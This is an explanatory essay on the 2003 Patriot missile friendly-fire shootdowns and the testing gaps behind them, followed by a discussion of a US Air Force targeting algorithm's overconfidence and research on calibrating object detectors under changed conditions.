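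The only confirmed misidentification here is the pilot's, so the incident should not count as a known classification error by Patriot. It does show that aircrews had begun to see Patriot as a threat. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on pilots who had to manoeuvre violently and call radar planes for help to make a Patriot battery break its lock. UPI (2003) reported that Nathan White, a Navy lieutenant, named Patriot as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home.

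### The F/A-18

By the time White died on 2 April, commanders had tried to reduce the risk of another shootdown like the Tornado's by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status, which gave commanders time to check the target again.

Crews in White's area also knew that Patriot could show missiles that did not exist. Riggs (2004), a CBS 11 television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, describes in *Blue On Blue* how he watched false missile tracks appear on the screens before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and the soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so the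 crews could not practise telling them from real ones. A battery in Jordan had had similar trouble, but units in different countries did not share what they had learned about such anomalies, as an Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Douglas, 2003), acknowledged.

White and another pilot were near Karbala in central Iraq, flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, when a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. The battalion's command centre marked the path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front detected what it took to be the same missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Because the reports seemed to confirm one another, all three groups of operators grew more confident.

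According to Riggs's unnamed sources, the symbol did not resemble any of the false tracks that the crew at the front knew, and several batteries appeared to be tracking the object. The sources also say the computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the crew's own position. Another screen would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked it. The crew had a matter of seconds, though the exact time is not known.

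An officer at the command centre ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready, a step commanders had added as a safeguard. According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare for a shot and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Because the track was already classified as a missile, making a launcher ready was the same as firing it, and two interceptors launched. White tried to evade them, but they hit his aircraft in less than ten seconds, according to his father's account in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News story copied by NBC News Clone.

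Central Command and Hawley explained the error differently. According to Central Command, radars detected White's jet and operators mistook it for a missile, though the published summary did not explain how. Hawley later said that there was no missile and that radar interference had produced a false track. In his account, the interceptor, a new model called PAC-3 that destroys its target by colliding with it, switched on its own seeker near the supposed missile's predicted position and found the F/A-18 instead.

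The two versions call for different remedies. If Patriot misclassified a real aircraft, better criteria for telling aircraft from missiles or a working IFF exchange could have prevented the shot. If the track was a phantom, better criteria might have helped little, because the software was not tracking the aircraft. Theodore Postol, a missile defence specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, favoured something close to the phantom explanation. He suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals, and that the computers had then matched the resulting false targets with real aircraft. He also thought the interceptors' homing was at fault, since they had made large course corrections to reach the jets.

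The evidence to settle the matter may not exist. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working that night. The Defense Science Board also said there was often too little data to establish exactly why the three incidents happened.

Minutes later, a second battery about 100 miles to the south nearly shot down White's wingman. Its screens showed the wingman's F/A-18 first as an unknown object and then as a ballistic missile, Riggs's sources told him. The crew had orders to launch, but they were further from the apparent threat and took the time to look at the flight data, and they held their fire. Both batteries ran the same software and made the same kind of error, and the main difference was how much time the crews had to check.

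### What the inquiries blamed

American and British investigators shared evidence on the Tornado and agreed that the Patriot crew had followed their rules, but not on whether the rules and the software were good enough. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board accepted that the IFF had failed but listed this as one of several contributory factors. Most of the others concerned Patriot or how the US Army used it.

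The board's main criticism of the software was that its criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were far too broad. They covered the many types available anywhere in the world, and a fighter descending towards its home airfield fitted them. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria reduce the risk of missing an unfamiliar missile. But the war was against one country with a limited arsenal, and thousands of friendly aircraft were overhead, so the broad criteria caused false alarms and probably added little protection.

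A working IFF would have saved the Tornado, as the board concluded, but narrower criteria for identifying missiles probably would have too. Central Command's explanation is therefore true but incomplete. Transponders break, and a rule that counts the lack of a reply as evidence of a missile puts any aircraft with a broken transponder in danger. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" throughout the war. This was no surprise, because it had also done so in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

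The Board also criticised the isolation of the batteries. Patriot, the radar planes and the Navy's air defence ships were supposed to share their data, but the links and the software for matching one system's tracks with another's were inadequate. The British board likewise thought that the crew that shot down the Tornado would have been more likely to recognise it as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had seen more of the surrounding airspace.

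In the F/A-18 case, however, sharing information made matters worse. Two batteries and a command centre agreed, and all were wrong. Agreement between sensors is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of two radars shows a false missile once in 1,000 observations. If the errors are independent, both radars will show one at the same moment once in a million. If a single source of interference causes both errors, both radars could show one nearly once in 1,000, and the second report adds almost nothing. A radar plane that was tracking White's jet as friendly could have contradicted the Patriot batteries, whereas another Patriot battery was likely to repeat their error.

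The Board also concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were "a poor match" for the war. The system was largely automatic, which would make sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many coalition aircraft were in the air. The Board wanted operators to have more control over each engagement.

Investigators also disagreed about individual blame for White's death. Central Command found that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status but decided not to discipline them. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who gave the order, on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered this judgment hindsight.

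Raytheon declined to give MIT Technology Review an interview, but its spokesman, Guy Shields, replied by e-mail that two of the main shortfalls, identification and awareness of the wider situation, were not limited to Patriot. This matches part of the Defense Science Board's findings but leaves out the Board's criticism of Patriot's own software and displays. Philip Coyle, who had headed the Pentagon's operational test office in the 1990s, thought the software was the main weakness.

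### Why crews trusted the software

The Army Research Laboratory looked into why the crews believed what they saw. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, had requested the review because he worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". He described their working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

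In a 2007 account, Hawley traced the problem to well before the war. Designers had automated one function after another without working out which tasks would remain for people or whether people could do them. Operators had become supervisors of a computer, but the Army went on training them as if they still ran the system by hand. The Army's board of inquiry criticised this training as "rote drills" and judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Douglas noted in an information paper that air defence soldiers knew very little about the software settings that determined how Patriot fought an air battle.

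Patriot doctrine was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley attributes that trust largely to Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, but a congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that Patriot had brought down no more than four of 47 Scuds. The Army nevertheless went on to cut the training and experience of its crews.

Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992 and the shootdowns proved him right. But the British board and the Defense Science Board, which had no such history, also found that the Army had taught crews to trust the software.

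Crews' trust in Patriot does not fully explain the shootdowns, though. The southern battery refused to shoot at White's wingman. The day after White's death, the battery at the front had lost contact with the command centre and was free to fire when its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, but its officers did not believe the display, according to Riggs. Crews could doubt Patriot when they had time or when the display was absurd. They were most likely to accept an error when the reported threat looked plausible and appeared to be heading straight at them.

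This makes the Board's remedy, more human control, harder to apply than it sounds. Hawley supported it in 2004 and later saw some improvements, including training in how to question a classification. By 2017 he doubted that people could reliably supervise such a system. They are poor at staying alert through long periods when nothing happens, and slow to understand a situation when they suddenly have to step in. Handing every decision to people would also fail against a large salvo of missiles, which is what the automatic mode is for. After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile would often have arrived before permission did. Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to engage, so the rule was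 never tested.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

Patriot was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles in Iraq, and the Defense Science Board called its performance in that role a "substantial success". Nine Iraqi missiles threatened areas Patriot was supposed to defend, and batteries engaged all nine. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, while the U.S. Army claims nine confirmed kills. None of the nine missiles damaged coalition forces. They were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, though the Board thought their short range made them harder to stop.

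Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights outnumbered the missiles by more than 4,000 to one. This is the base rate problem from the formula for precision, but real targets were even rarer here than in the earlier example of one in 1,000.

US Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two mistaken engagements were 18% of the total, a share Hawley called unacceptable. The error rate was far lower when measured against the 41,000 sorties flown by friendly aircraft, at one per 20,500 sorties, or about 0.005%.

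Two errors in 41,000 sorties still overstates Patriot's failure rate, because a flight could pass more than one battery. The coalition deployed about 60 fire units, the Board's term for a battery with its radar and launchers. If each had observed every sortie once, there would have been 41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million observations, or one error per 1.2 million. The true number of observations is unknown, since most flights were out of range of most batteries, while some batteries observed the same aircraft repeatedly. The Board put the number of possible observations in the millions and concluded that even very unlikely failures could kill friendly crews.

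The table shows how the error rate per sortie would have affected the outcome, assuming that Patriot engaged all nine missiles in every case.

| Wrong engagements per friendly sortie | Expected number in 41,000 sorties | Share of all engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (as in 2003) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.09 | 1% |

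For 99% of engagements to be against real missiles, the error rate would have had to be about 22 times lower. Two errors are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If they were independent, they would be statistically compatible with any rate from roughly one in 170,000 to one in 5,700.

The rate also measures the combined performance of the software and the crews. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, so Patriot's classification was wrong far more often than once in 20,500 sorties. In nearly all of those cases, the crew held its fire, the launcher was on standby, or the track disappeared before a missile was fired.

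The same arithmetic shows why IFF silence was weak evidence of a missile. If, hypothetically, one friendly flight in 100 had failed to answer, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights and only nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 40 to one. Patriot therefore had to rely almost entirely on speed and flight path to tell them apart, and the limits it used for anti-radiation missiles were very wide.

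The inquiries proposed narrower criteria and a reliable IFF, which would lower the chance of an error each time a battery observes a friendly aircraft. The Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would reduce how often a battery has to classify one. The corridors would help even if the software did not improve.

Shootdowns of friendly aircraft were so rare that a test could easily have ended without one. At the rate seen in 2003, the chance of that in a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have been about 95%. The misclassifications that led to the shootdowns were more common, and the Army's operational tests had revealed some before the war.

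## What tests had and had not shown about Patriot

Shortly before the invasion, Brigadier General Howard Bromberg, who commanded the Army's air and missile defence headquarters in Kuwait, told Riggs that the numerous test shots before Patriot's latest upgrade made him comfortable with it. Soldiers told the same reporter that they had never seen anything like the false missile tracks on their screens. But problems resembling the shootdowns had come up in testing. Patriot crews had been "shooting down" friendly aircraft in exercises since 1988, and the Army's own operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks. Some of the 2003 problems do seem to have been new, mostly because testers had never created the conditions for them.

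### Simulated shootdowns from 1988 to 2002

Before Patriot, American fighters and surface-to-air missiles kept to separate zones, but Patriot's longer range reached into the fighters' zones. In a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, the organisers jammed radios and IFF signals. When friendly fighters strayed into the missiles' zone, Patriot batteries "fired" on them 50% of the time. With IFF working again, the figure fell to 6%. UPI took these numbers from a master's thesis by Jeffrey Chlebowski, a retired Marine Corps major. *Joint Engagement Zone (JEZ)* (Grosvenor, 1991), a study by a US Air Force major, also cited two Green Flag exercises as evidence that missiles sharing airspace with friendly fighters cause more fratricide.

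*Who Goes There*, a 1993 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, named joint air defence as a case in which the risk of fratricide was the main constraint on tactics. That August the military tested Patriot and other systems in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. According to UPI, the National Research Council later called the results "disturbing" and the simulated fratricide unacceptably high. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* quotes a 1996 Pentagon report on "very high" fratricide levels in the early 1990s. That report may concern the same trials, so it may not be independent evidence.

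Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational tests from 1994 to 2001, described range tests to CBS News in which pilots flew real aircraft and soldiers operated Patriot without live missiles. He said the soldiers would have shot down friendly planes if the missiles had been live. The military confirmed similar problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, a Patriot unit would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, using details from the US Joint Forces Command, that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 evaluation and made "simulated, unintended engagements" in April 2002, less than a year before the invasion.

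These accounts show that the problem existed, but they don't give the number of friendly flights, which is needed to work out how common it was. It is also unclear from them whether the crews mistook friendly aircraft for enemy aircraft or fired because the software had labelled the aircraft as missiles. The Green Flag results seem to reflect the first mistake, whereas both shootdowns in 2003 involved the second.

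The best evidence that testers had seen Patriot's automated engagement software misclassify tracks comes from Hawley, who reviewed some 20 years of Patriot assessments and test reports and found the problem in a series of operational tests. Upgrades did not fully fix it, and operator training never covered it. Crews went on believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

One known way to reduce the risk was to keep batteries on "weapons hold", which allows them to fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Commanders did this with Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War, and no battery fired on an allied aircraft. In 2003 the batteries that Riggs accompanied were on "weapons free" and could launch without higher approval. Weapons hold might not have saved either aircraft, though, because both Patriot crews saw what looked like a missile heading for their own battery.

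A 1995 simulation study had suggested that crews also wait 60 seconds before firing. In the simulation, friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, and hostile aircraft for at least 90. Waiting reduced the likelihood of fratricide by 86% and let no additional hostile aircraft through, according to UPI. But a crew can wait that long only if it thinks the target is an aircraft rather than a missile.

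### The 1996 operational test

An operational test could also miss the problem if it flew too few friendly aircraft. *Test and Evaluation Plan (TEP) for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3) Configuration-2* (Ash, Coard and colleagues, 1996) sets out the Army's plan for testing a Patriot upgrade in Texas and New Mexico. The table compares the plan's field exercises with the Defense Science Board's figures for the war.

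| | Field exercises planned for 1996 | War in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three exercises of 72 hours | 30 days |
| Patriot batteries | 3 | About 60 |
| Friendly flights | 28 | About 41,000 |
| Hostile targets | 188 aircraft flights | 9 missiles engaged |

Even if the crews had engaged none of the 28 friendly aircraft, the true error rate could still have been about 10%, which would mean some 4,100 wrong engagements over 41,000 flights. At the much lower rate seen in 2003, the chance of at least one wrong engagement in 28 flights would have been about 1 in 730.

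The mix of targets in the tests would also have hidden errors. If Patriot had engaged every hostile aircraft and one friendly aircraft in ten, about three of its 191 engagements, or 1.5%, would have been wrong. In the war, friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, so with the same error rates almost all of Patriot's engagements would have been wrong.

The plan ruled out real anti-radiation missiles because of safety and cost. Crews would instead face simulated ones, using real Patriot equipment connected to a simulator at White Sands. The Army had used this simulator since the early 1980s without formally validating it, and planned to accredit it just before the trials. This mattered because the upgrade included new software that recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profiles. A rule of this kind later classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

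For these missiles, the plan measured the share that Patriot classified correctly. Broad criteria raise this detection rate, but the rate doesn't count aircraft that also fit the criteria and could be misclassified as missiles. The plan also measured whether Patriot identified aircraft as friendly, hostile or unknown, but with so few friendly flights, these measures could reveal only frequent errors.

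Patriot also had to meet a limit on erroneous engagements, including those against spurious targets. Ash and colleagues left that requirement for a later test with newer classification software. On mission performance, the main question, the upgrade could pass by classifying and intercepting targets better than the previous version, so a weakness that both versions shared would not necessarily count against it.

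*PATRIOT PAC-3 Missile System*, part of the fiscal 1998 report by the test office DOT&E, described the 1996 test as "successfully conducted" and didn't mention fratricide. The phrase may mean only that the test went according to plan. By the time of the report, the Army had fielded the upgrade.

### Why hitting missiles says little about sparing aircraft

The test shots that reassured Bromberg mainly measured the detection rate and the later steps up to the hit. In an intercept test, the range staff launch a target, and the battery has to track and destroy it. If a drone aircraft flies as well, it is usually there as a second target, so shooting it down is a success. Such a test can't measure a false alarm rate unless there are also objects in the sky that the battery should leave alone.

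The newer interceptor, PAC-3, did worse in operational tests than in developmental ones, but the problem was hitting targets rather than recognizing them. According to the Arms Control Association, it missed one of ten targets in developmental testing, then had problems in every operational test between February and May 2002. In those four tests, two of seven PAC-3 missiles destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch, the Los Angeles Times reported.

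In the war, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened its defended areas, apparently with success. It mostly used older PAC-2 interceptors. Boese reports that PAC-3 destroyed two missiles with four interceptors. Patriot therefore did better at interception than these test results suggested it would, perhaps because the Iraqi missiles were easier targets, but it made fatal errors in classification.

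### False tracks from several batteries

In the F/A-18 shootdown, reports from two batteries and a command centre seemed to confirm one another. The Army's simulators could not easily have reproduced this. According to DOT&E, the first operational test to synchronise two simulators, so that a battalion command post could see the combined air picture from two batteries, ran from November 2009 to July 2010. DOT&E was also still asking the Army to make the simulators model IFF. This suggests that, seven years after the Tornado's IFF failed, crews still couldn't realistically practise dealing with an IFF failure in a simulator.

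However, the false tracks may not have occurred only in war. Riggs's sources said that they continued in training exercises at Fort Bliss, Texas, in the months after the invasion. If radars close to one another caused them, as Theodore Postol suspected, the Army might have discovered the problem by placing a few upgraded batteries near each other in the United States.

### The same recommendations, year after year

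After 2003 the Army wrote new software to correct many of the deficiencies seen in Iraq and tested it with soldiers in 2006. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of that test, reports that simulated fratricides were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks. The crews had been poorly prepared, so it is hard to tell how much the software contributed to these problems. According to Hawley, the request to release the software to units mostly left out the human performance problems.

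In its fiscal 2010 report, DOT&E said the Army had dealt with two of ten earlier recommendations. The other eight included testing Patriot in exercises with other services and allies, and flight testing it against an anti-radiation missile. The office also thought Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training.

Six years later, DOT&E reported for fiscal 2016 that the flight test was in the approved test plan but that the Army had deferred it to 2021 because no suitable target was available. The report also listed familiar faults from developmental testing of new software. Patriot did not always correctly classify its targets, which were mostly simulated, and its IFF sent too many interrogations and seemed to work less well than in the previous version. The Army corrected the IFF software and planned to check the fixes in the operational test.

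Patriot intercepted all five targets in that operational test's flights, from June to November 2017. But in its fiscal 2017 report, DOT&E found, as in three earlier operational tests, that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. It also repeated its recommendations for an anti-radiation missile test and for exercises with "large numbers of different aircraft types". It is unclear whether the Army has since carried out either recommendation. The Pentagon's decision to end public reports on weapons testing will make it harder to find out.

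The exercises would do more to prevent another shootdown than a flight test against a real anti-radiation missile. The flight test would show how Patriot detects and handles such a missile, which could help engineers validate their simulations and perhaps narrow the criteria for classifying a target as one. But it wouldn't measure how often Patriot misclassifies fighters as missiles. To measure that, the Army has to have Patriot track many fighters.

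### What the Army knew before the war

The Army had ample warning that IFF was unreliable, that Patriot crews engaged friendly aircraft in crowded airspace, and that the software misclassified tracks. Hawley says Patriot's human factors specialists had seen signs of trouble in earlier tests but raised no alarm. Others dismissed such findings as isolated training issues to fix later, and fixed few of them. Coyle told CBS News that hitting the target had taken priority over preventing friendly fire. Training followed the same priority. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

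An earlier Defense Science Board task force had found "no crisis" in combat identification as a whole, although it recommended another $25 million a year for test support. By 2003 the Senate Armed Services Committee was complaining that the armed forces had been too slow to meet "longstanding" identification needs.

The Army knew that Patriot misclassified tracks and assumed that operators would compensate, but according to Hawley, no test checked whether they could. The Army could have tested this fairly simply by showing crews a friendly aircraft displayed with a missile symbol, giving them as little time as they would have in combat, and counting how often they held fire.

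The Army probably did not know that a fighter descending towards Ali Al Salem would match the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, or that several Patriot units could appear to confirm the same nonexistent ballistic missile. Larger and more realistic tests might have revealed both problems. They would have taught the Army less about the general danger to friendly aircraft, which the exercises of 1997, 2000 and 2002 had already shown again.

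## A US Air Force algorithm that was confident and wrong

Newer target recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to each label, so that a person can check the doubtful ones first. In December 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental algorithm whose scores would have misled anyone who used them this way, because it was right about 25% of the time but its stated confidence was about 90%.

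### Three changes at once

The general was Daniel Simpson, the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The main source, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, dates his remarks only to a Monday. He probably made them at a military intelligence conference on Monday, 6 December 2021, where Scrinopskie (2021) photographed him for *Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, USAF Delivers Remarks at DoDIIS21*. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the Defense One article in its news digest a week later.

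The algorithm looked for surface-to-surface missiles. It performed well at first and badly after the Air Force gave it different data.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | One sensor | A different sensor |
| Viewing angle | Oblique | Nearly vertical |
| Targets | A single missile | Several missiles |
| Share correct | "Performed well", no figure | "Maybe about 25 percent" |
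| Stated confidence | Not given | About 90% |

In the article's headline, 90% is the confidence that the software reported in the second setting, and 25% is its accuracy there. Nobody has published its accuracy in the first setting, so the size of the drop is unknown.

The change was bigger than the "subtle tweak" Defense One called it. A new sensor can have a different resolution, a missile has a different outline from above, and software trained to find one missile may merge two that are parked close together. Simpson did not say how the algorithm performed with only one of these changes, so we can't tell which of them caused the failure. He blamed the data rather than the algorithm, saying "we fed it the wrong training data."

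The account comes from one official's remarks at a public event. The Air Force has not published the images, the name of the algorithm or the number of missiles, and Simpson's "maybe about" suggests a figure quoted from memory. If the 25% meant 5 correct answers out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. If it meant 250 out of 1,000, the range would be about 22% to 28%. The software was badly overconfident in either case, but the smaller sample would leave the degree of overconfidence very uncertain.

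It is also unclear what counted as a correct answer. Detectors draw a box around each object, and testers usually count the box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, showed how harsh this rule is on small objects in infrared images from drones. If a person fills a 4-by-12-pixel box and the detector's box is off by two pixels horizontally and one vertically, the overlap is only 0.30. The rule counts this as an error, although an analyst would see that the box is on the person. If the missiles were small in the overhead images and the testers used a strict rule, slightly misplaced boxes could account for part of the 75% error rate.

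The failure occurred in a test of an experimental program, not in combat, and the Air Force found the weakness before anyone depended on the software.

### Measuring calibration

If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the reports it scores at 0.8 are correct, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings. To measure calibration, testers group the reports by confidence score and compare each group's average score with the share of its reports that were correct. Here is an invented example with 200 reports.

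| Average stated confidence | Reports | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 5 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (reports in group / all reports) × |share correct − average confidence|

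In the example, this comes to (100 × 15 + 60 × 5 + 40 × 5) / 200 = 10 percentage points. For detectors, the share correct is the precision within each group, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). The calculation therefore excludes targets that the detector missed.

Simpson gave only one pair of figures, so all the algorithm's reports have to go into a single group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 90 − 25 = 65 percentage points. Someone who took the confidence at face value would expect 10 errors in 100 reports, but about 75 were wrong. Splitting the reports into finer groups could not bring the calibration error below 65 points, because the formula uses the absolute value of each group's gap, so overconfidence in one group can't cancel underconfidence in another.

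This assumes that 90% was the average confidence. Simpson said the algorithm "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", which could also mean that it gave high scores to nine reports out of ten. In that case the software was still overconfident, but the 65-point figure would be only a rough guide.

An algorithm can be well calibrated and still recognize targets poorly. If this one had given every report a confidence of 25%, it would have been perfectly calibrated but wrong just as often.

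### How the score stays high on unfamiliar images

In a typical neural network, the last layer converts a raw score for each category into numbers between zero and one that add up to one, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains. The results look like probabilities, but nothing in this step guarantees that they match how often the network is right. The standard conversion, called softmax, is

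confidence in category *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*z*) over all categories

where *z* is the raw score. Suppose a network can choose between a missile, a truck and a building, and its raw scores are 4, 1 and 1. Its confidence in "missile" is then 91%. If an unfamiliar image gives much lower raw scores of −6, −9 and −9, the confidence is again 91%, because only the differences between the scores matter. The image may resemble none of the three categories, but the network has to divide 100% among them. Simpson did not say whether the Air Force's algorithm worked like this, though most image classifiers of the time did.

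In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 image-recognition networks on satellite and aerial pictures with added artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur. With medium cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and almost all the networks became overconfident. Networks pre-trained on satellite or aerial images were as well calibrated on clean pictures as those pre-trained on everyday photographs, but they became more overconfident when the pictures were degraded.

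Lehmann and colleagues looked for the reason in the networks' internal representations. When cloud or noise covered a picture, these representations changed less in the networks pre-trained on satellite images than in the others, but lost just as much useful information. The confidence of the networks pre-trained on satellite images also hardly changed. One plausible explanation is that the pre-training rewarded these networks for ignoring small disturbances, and they also ignored disturbances that hid the object. The evidence is correlational, so this remains a hypothesis. The study tested classifiers, which label a whole picture, rather than detectors, which have to find something in it.

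An object's surroundings can also affect a detector's confidence. When Zhang and Su moved the same people in infrared images onto different backgrounds, the detector's confidence changed. Warm pavement and vehicles can look like a person at low resolution, and if a detector was trained on many images of people near warm surfaces, a warm surface may raise its confidence that a person is present.

A lower base rate alone could produce Simpson's figures, even if the software told missiles from other objects just as well as before. Suppose that half the candidate objects in the first setting were missiles and that reports with a score of 90% were right 90% of the time. A missile was then nine times as likely as another object to get that score. If the second setting had 27 other objects for every missile, the odds would be 9 to 27, and only 25% of the reports with that score would be right. There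 is no sign that this happened, and Simpson's explanation is more natural given the new sensor and angle. But he did not say how many other objects the images contained, and more training pictures would not be the obvious remedy for a base rate problem.

### Sorting by confidence

An analyst who doesn't have time to check every report will probably accept the most confident ones and spend the available time checking the rest. If the analyst accepts 200 missile reports with a confidence of about 90%, about 20 will be false if the software is well calibrated. With the Air Force algorithm in its second setting, about 150 would be false.

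Scores that are all too high can still be useful if real missiles tend to score higher than false ones, because an analyst who works down the list from the top will find most of the real ones early. If false missiles score as high as real ones, sorting the list doesn't help. Simpson's two figures are averages and are consistent with either case.

Lehmann and colleagues tested whether a user could avoid errors by setting aside the least confident answers. This failed under the heaviest cloud, where only 15% of the answers were correct but the networks were so confident that a cut-off would have let nearly all of them through. A buyer also could not have avoided the problem by choosing the network with the best calibration on clean pictures, because the ranking on clean pictures had almost no relation to the ranking under medium or heavy cloud.

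A cut-off also determines how many targets the analyst never sees. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that two earlier detector studies set their cut-offs on familiar images and kept them when conditions changed, which gives no guarantee about how many objects the detector will then miss.

### Detectors in bad weather and new cities

Calibration doesn't always get worse when conditions change. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime street scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Calibration error rose from 20 percentage points in clear weather to 28 in rain for Faster R-CNN, and from 44 in clear weather to 58 at night for DETR. The other three detectors, all from the YOLO family, stayed at about 2 points or less in every condition, although their detection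 scores fell by more than half at night.

The YOLO result is partly due to what the calibration error leaves out. The error doesn't rise when a detector misses a dark truck. The average error can also be low if a detector correctly gives scores near zero to a great many faint detections, since these can outnumber the confident detections that a user would act on.

DETR's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 58 points at night, close to the Air Force algorithm's 65, but DETR's gap was already 44 points in clear weather. The Air Force algorithm may also have been overconfident before the sensor changed, in which case the new conditions explain only part of its gap. Simpson did not give the algorithm's confidence in the first setting, which would show whether it was already overconfident.

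Engineers can correct a detector's confidence scores after training, which they call recalibration. They run the detector on labelled images it was not trained on and record how often it is right at each level of confidence. If reports with a score of 90% turn out to be right 70% of the time, the software then shows 70% instead. Isotonic regression does this with a curve that never falls as the original score rises. Temperature scaling is simpler and divides all the raw scores by one number. For example, dividing raw scores of 4, 1 and 1 by two lowers the confidence in the first from 91% to 69%.

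In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested, among other things, whether such a correction still works when conditions change. They used two detectors for self-driving cars, one using cameras and one using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They fitted the corrections on normal data, then applied ten kinds of artificial corruption at three levels of severity. The table gives the average calibration error in percentage points, with a separate isotonic correction for each type of object.

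| | Normal data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, uncorrected | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| Camera, recalibrated | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Lidar, uncorrected | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Lidar, recalibrated | 1.9 | 7.1 |

The corruption more than doubled the recalibrated detectors' calibration error, but they were still better calibrated on corrupted data than the uncorrected detectors were on normal data. A single correction for all types of object helped much less, lowering the camera detector's error on corrupted data from 13.0 to about 12 points. When the team fitted a separate correction for each type on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore, it cut the camera detector's error from 10.1 to 5.1 points.

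Beemelmanns and colleagues then had the software check how closely each detection resembled correct detections from the training data, so that it could adjust its confidence in unfamiliar ones. This further reduced the error in Singapore, to 3.6 points, but made little difference on the corrupted data.

Recalibration works less well when the change is large. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that it clearly helped image classifiers under mild corruption, but under severe corruption it could leave them worse calibrated than no recalibration at all. In the study by Lehmann and colleagues, temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean pictures could not correct for the effects of cloud and noise. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reported that isotonic regression brought little improvement or made calibration worse on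 MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles.

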